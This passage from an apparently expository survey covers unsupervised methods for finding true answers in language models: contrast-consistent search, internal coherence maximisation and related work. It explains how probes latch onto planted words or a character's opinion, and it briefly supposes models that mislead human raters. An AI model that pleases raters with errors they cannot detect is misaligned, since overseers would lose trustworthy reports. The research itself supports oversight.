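| Cityscapes, A to B | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.113 |
| Cityscapes, B to A | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.146 |

The combined version beat CycleGAN in five of the six comparisons, but its advantage depended on the weight given to likelihood. On Maps from B to A, a weight of 0.00001 gave an error of 0.090, and a weight ten times larger gave 0.136, which is worse than CycleGAN. Grover and colleagues chose the weight by cross-validation but don't say whether they used paired images to do it. If they did, the pairs helped select the solution even though the networks never trained on them.

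### Thousands of runs with the same ambiguity

The largest study of this kind of selection is about disentanglement, which means learning to represent images so that each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor, such as size or brightness. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is impossible from unlabelled images without assumptions about the methods and the data.

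The argument is close to the one for image translation. Suppose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Then

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent standard normals, but each of them mixes size with brightness. A model could generate exactly the same images from either pair of variables. If the factors are independent but not normal, converting them to normal variables first leads to the same ambiguity. This doesn't conflict with the earlier theorem on separating mixed signals, which makes the additional assumption that the signals are mixed linearly.

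Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using the leading methods of the time with many settings and random seeds. They could score every model because the true factors were known. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and a lucky seed with poor settings often beat an unlucky seed with good ones. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels.

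Disentanglement is a much less favourable case than word translation, where Conneau and colleagues had a label-free measure that tracked accuracy. If a paper reports only its best disentangled model, chosen using labels, readers could think that the training objective had found the factors.

### When we can check the assumption

In all these experiments, success depends on an assumption outside the matching loss, such as similar geometry, small movement or a particular choice of settings. How well we can check that assumption depends on what it is and what other data we have.

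Unpaired data can show that the true map isn't orthogonal. If no orthogonal map makes two clouds overlap, the true map can't be orthogonal, just as no rigid map turns a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 into one with sides 3, 4 and 6. We could also compare the shapes before training. Søgaard and colleagues used dictionary translations to compute their graph difference, but the 2020 paper on dictionary induction computed it from the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, which requires no dictionary. If an orthogonal map does make the clouds overlap closely, that is encouraging, because most pairs of clouds can't be matched this way. It doesn't prove that the map pairs the right points, since a true function that scrambled the points first would produce the same two clouds. A flexible network can match clouds of any shape, so a close overlap doesn't provide even this partial evidence.

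Known pairs provide a more direct check, and a few can be enough to show that a translation between text embeddings is completely wrong. Such a translation will rank the correct vector first among 8,192 only about once in 8,192 attempts, so its chance of getting even one of ten known pairs right is roughly 0.1 per cent. A translation with 90 per cent accuracy should get about nine right. Ten pairs are much less useful for finding local mistakes. If the translation is wrong only for one topic that makes up 2 per cent of the texts, ten random pairs will miss that topic about 82 per cent of the time.

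When no pairs exist, the method can only be tested on a similar problem that has them. Conneau and colleagues could rely on a linear map because others had tested one with dictionaries. The English–Finnish results show that such evidence can fail to apply to the next problem, even when the method and the kind of data are the same.

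## Experiments on finding true answers in language models without labels

A language model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. Either model may still represent the difference between true and false statements internally. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find this difference without using any correct answers. Its loss function constrains the solution even less than distribution matching does, yet the method often worked.

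### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search, turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A language model reads each statement, and the researchers record its activations, the list of numbers the model computes internally at the last word. The most obvious difference between the two lists comes from the last word itself. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

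A probe then turns each list of activations φ into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts only the weights θ and the constant b, not the language model. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for its output on the "No" statement. The loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

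The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term measures confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. After training, the probe's answer is yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets. Its accuracy, averaged over five models, was 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that half were yes and half no, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7. Contrast-consistent search was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as asking directly. They also put several wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 per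 cent when asked directly, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8, so the method was not just copying the model's output.

These figures depend on the correct answers in one way. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two groups of questions should be "yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. They also describe a way to choose between them without labels, using statements joined with "and".

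### Reversing any set of answers

The loss on each question depends only on p⁺ and p⁻, and the total loss is the average over questions. The total loss therefore depends only on the distribution of the pairs (p⁺, p⁻), so swapping pairs between questions does not change it.

The loss also has a larger symmetry, because we can swap p⁺ and p⁻ for any set of questions, and leave the others alone, without changing it. The loss depends only on the sum p⁺ + p⁻ and the smaller of the two probabilities, and both stay the same after a swap. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) both have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. But the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.85 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, so the swap reverses the probe's answer.

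In contrast-consistent search, an unrestricted probe has zero loss if it gives every question either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Swapping the two values for any of the n questions keeps the loss at zero, so 2ⁿ labellings have zero loss. Distribution matching would at least fix the share of yes answers, because it has a target distribution, which contrast-consistent search lacks. For four questions, two of which have the answer yes, distribution matching allows the 6 labellings with two yeses, while contrast-consistent search allows all 16, including yes to everything. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most of their datasets, for which an unrestricted probe would have 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, labellings with zero loss.

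*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about this ambiguity. The first is that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one irrelevant to the truth, there is a probe with zero loss that predicts exactly that feature. These features are the 2ⁿ labellings above. The second is that for any probe, even an imperfect one, and any labelling, there is another probe that has the same loss and produces that labelling.

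Farquhar and colleagues use a slightly different change in their proof of the second theorem. Where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, they replace both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 minus their value. This turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8) and lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term rewards closeness to 0 but not to 1. They therefore use a symmetrised loss, in which the confidence term is the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ instead gives the same conclusion for the original loss, except where the average prediction is exactly one half. For a perfect probe the two changes are identical, since both turn (1, 0) into (0, 1).

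### What a linear probe can represent

The theorems allow any function from statements to probabilities, but the probes used in practice are linear. One could reply that a linear probe can't produce most of the 2ⁿ labellings, so the truth may be one of the few it can produce.

How much this helps depends on the number of questions. The probe answers yes exactly when θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is positive, where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the normalised activations of the two statements. It therefore divides the difference vectors φ⁺ − φ⁻ with a flat boundary through the origin. For n vectors in general position in d dimensions, a standard formula gives the number of possible divisions as

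2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)].

With 20 questions and 3 dimensions this is 382, out of more than a million labellings.

But the language models' activations in these experiments have a thousand or more dimensions. A linear probe can produce every labelling with at least one yes and one no, with a loss as close to zero as we like, if there are at least twice as many dimensions as questions and the only linear relations among the activations are those that normalisation creates. It can't answer yes to every training question, because the normalised differences add up to zero and so can't all be on the same side of the boundary. The reply therefore works only when the number of questions is much larger than half the number of dimensions.

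Even with many questions, restricting the probe to be linear excludes only labellings that the model does not represent linearly. Burns has suggested that few features of a model would behave like truth, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because they expect a model that predicts internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent under negation as the truth. They say their theorems don't show which probe will result from training, so they ran experiments to find out.

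### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models: T5-11B, a version of it with extra training in following instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both statements about a given review. They then trained 50 linear probes from different random starting points.

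On Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100 per cent accuracy. Two simpler methods also detected the added words. Principal component analysis classifies questions along the direction in which the difference vectors vary most, and k-means sorts the vectors into two clusters.

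It may seem odd that a probe can detect "Banana" and have a low loss. The word appears in both statements, so a probe that responded only to its presence would give p⁺ = p⁻. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it happens. A model can represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, so the added word may change how strongly "positive" and "negative" affect the activations. Suppose one activation has these values:

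| Added word | "positive", before | "negative", before | "positive", after normalising | "negative", after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the last two columns show what remains after subtracting it. A probe that puts a large weight on this activation gives nearly (1, 0) to every "Banana" prompt and nearly (0, 1) to every "Shed" prompt. The normalisation was meant to remove a distraction but created this new one, so the probe's loss is almost zero even though its output has nothing to do with the reviews.

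Laurito and colleagues also show why large differences attract these probes. If X and Y are the normalised values of a feature in the "Yes" and "No" statements, the variance of their difference is

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The difference between a probe's values for a statement and its negation is large when the values are far from zero, which makes the probe confident, and have opposite signs, which makes it consistent. Contrast-consistent search therefore tends to find much the same direction as principal component analysis, which uses no concept of truth or negation. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

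In other cases the truth was the more prominent feature. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, principal component analysis and k-means remained accurate despite the added words, and contrast-consistent search sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. With T5-11B on the same task, all the unsupervised methods performed close to chance, although a linear probe trained with labels solved it. This is the clearest evidence against relying on linearity, because the activations contained the answer in linear form but it wasn't prominent enough for a method without labels to find.

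The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, assigned her a random opinion of the review, and then asked "What do you think?" On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant and showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the final word of the statement, rather than any representation of what Alice believes.

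To avoid such a visible cue, they ran a third experiment in which the prompt never gave Alice's opinion about the text. Instead, it included examples in which she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. But the other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on companies, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. Laurito and colleagues also could not reproduce the effect in three other models. The evidence that probes pick up a character's unstated beliefs is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they pick up explicit distractions.

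Experiments with planted words don't measure how common such distractions are in ordinary data. Farquhar and colleagues partly address this with a test that has no planted words. They compared three prompts that a researcher might naturally use on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With Chinchilla, accuracy was higher when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Someone without labels would not have known to prefer those prompts.

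Laurito and colleagues propose a partial remedy: group the pairs of statements by the average of their two activations and normalise each group separately. In the table above, this would put "Banana" and "Shed" in different groups and reduce all four values to zero. In tests on Mistral-7B with random words added, the method raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of principal component analysis from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

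### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model's own predictions to choose between labellings. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, scores a complete set of labels by

α·Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Here P is the probability that a pretrained model, trained only to predict text, gives to the label yᵢ after reading the question xᵢ and all the other questions with their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can continue. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as true. Without the contradiction term, giving every example the same label could also score well, because identical labels are easy to predict.

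This score depends on which question gets which label, not only on the output distribution. If we swap a true label with a false one, the counts stay the same, but the model has to predict a different label for each of the two questions. Suppose the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 when the labels are correct and 0.5 when they follow no pattern. The log probabilities sum to −0.42 in the first case and −2.77 in the second. The pretrained model supplies information about which answer belongs to which question, which the earlier ambiguity theorems assume the learner lacks. It can also settle which group should be called "true", because it learned from ordinary text how people use the word.

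Trying all possible labellings would take too long, so the program searches for a good one. It starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the labels it finds.

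The table gives accuracies in per cent. The labels in the second column come from an answer key, except for Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, where they come from paid annotators.

| Task | With supplied labels | Internal coherence | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Checking answers about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
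| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

People reached only about 60 per cent on the blog posts, so the method can bring out abilities that human labellers don't have. The comparison with contrast-consistent search is less informative about the two scores themselves, because contrast-consistent search trained only a linear probe, while Wen and colleagues' method also trained the language model. Wen and colleagues did, however, give contrast-consistent search the best layer and the better direction.

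Wen and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the method's own labels. The model learned less from these than from the method's labels, so the method's errors seem to be systematic. Wen and colleagues suspect that its labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. When they removed the penalty for contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label for every example, but the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse.

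Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to pick the better poem in each pair without giving it this preference. It did no better than guessing. No method could do better on average over possible readers, because a second reader who prefers the poem without the sun would supply the same unlabelled pairs. Any method that is right 70 per cent of the time for one reader is therefore right 30 per cent of the time for the other.

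In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This is evidence that a reward learned without human labels can still work when an assistant is trained to maximise it. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so an error that both reward models shared would not have lowered the scores.

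### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a model:

χ = log₂ P(y₁ | x₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | x₂, with x₁ and y₁ given) + …

To compute χ, the model predicts each answer from the ones before it, whereas in internal coherence maximisation it predicts each answer from all the others. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the two objectives closely related but not identical. Rounded up, −χ is the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's predictions, so a coherent set of answers has a short description.

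A short description makes it easier to trust an accuracy measured on a sample. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set of answers has an overall accuracy that differs from its accuracy on those N questions by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)).

For a description of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.32 with 1,000 known answers and 0.10 with 10,000. With no known answers, the theorem gives no guarantee. It therefore covers learning from some labelled examples and doesn't contradict the impossibility results for learning from none.

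A second theorem shows that the best model for measuring coherence is the one whose predictions are closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available. Here "best" means that the choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy in unlikely, unfavourable cases, and they caution that another method could still do better on typical problems.

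They explain methods that use no labelled examples by arguing that a pretrained model already reflects the correct answers in its training data, so maximising coherence alone has nearly the same effect as also fitting those answers. They conjecture the conditions under which this holds, and give a heuristic argument but no proof.

The theory also suggests how coherence could lead to the wrong labels. Suppose each of 100 prompts includes a professor's opinion. If the model can predict each true label from the others with probability 0.8, the true labels take about 32 bits to describe. If it can predict "the professor agrees" with probability 0.95, labels that follow the professor take only about 7 bits, so they are more coherent. A better search for coherent labels would then find the professor's answers more reliably.

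Qiu and colleagues' experiments are preliminary. They repeatedly resampled a small Llama model's answers to 100 school maths problems, each time showing it answers to other problems. Averaged over 100 repetitions, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds, and on new problems it rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The best round of each repetition averaged 45.9 per cent, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. In early trials, the model sometimes settled on coherent but wrong answers. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of the new answers using only the original prompt.

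### Tests with features other than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on data containing other patterns that a method could find instead of the truth. They used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They replaced internal coherence maximisation with bootstrapped prompting, which shows the model its own earlier labels as examples and asks it to label again. This method needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in previous work. They also tested probes trained on an easy task with known answers, deciding which of two numbers is larger, hoping that the probes would also work on harder tasks.

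In the first test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was more correct. Adding a sentence to each prompt in which a professor gave the answer of one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution instead left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing its tense left most within 2 points. Accuracy fell more when the distraction was stronger, as we would expect if these methods find whatever is most prominent.

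Other datasets also had competing features. One contained political statements labelled both as true or false and as left-wing or right-wing. Every method's answers fitted the political leaning better than the truth when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method's still did when it asked about truth. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting fitted the toxicity labels at least about as well as the labels for explicit content. Changing the question is therefore often not enough to make a method find a different feature.

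Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first combines many probes, either random directions or the first 128 or 256 principal components, and weights them by how well they agree with each other or by how well they do on the easy task. On the political statements, combinations of principal components were the only methods that fitted the truth better than the leaning when the prompt asked about truth. The second trains a single probe on the loss of contrast-consistent search together with the labelled easy task. Each remedy sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably across the tests. Laurito and colleagues' separate normalisation, which had worked when the distraction was random words, made no appreciable difference when it was the professor's answer.

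Unbalanced data caused a different problem. Normalisation prevents a probe from labelling the whole training set "true" or the whole set "false", so a probe cannot give the right labels when every solution in the set is correct. Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis became much less accurate in this case. Yet when every solution was wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers because the same argument applies.

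Such imbalance is likely in practice, because people often want to detect rare events. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe, then measured how often each method gave a safe sequence a better score than a malicious one. No method trained on these sequences did so more than 75 per cent of the time. The probe trained only on comparing numbers did so 87 per cent of the time with the larger model, but only 67 per cent with the smaller one. The easy task does not have this imbalance, so its labels helped here, provided the model was large enough for what the probe learned to carry over.

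In the last test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80 per cent of the time. But all the methods without labels for the task scored the political opinions about as extremely as the maths, so an extreme score did not show that a statement could be true or false.
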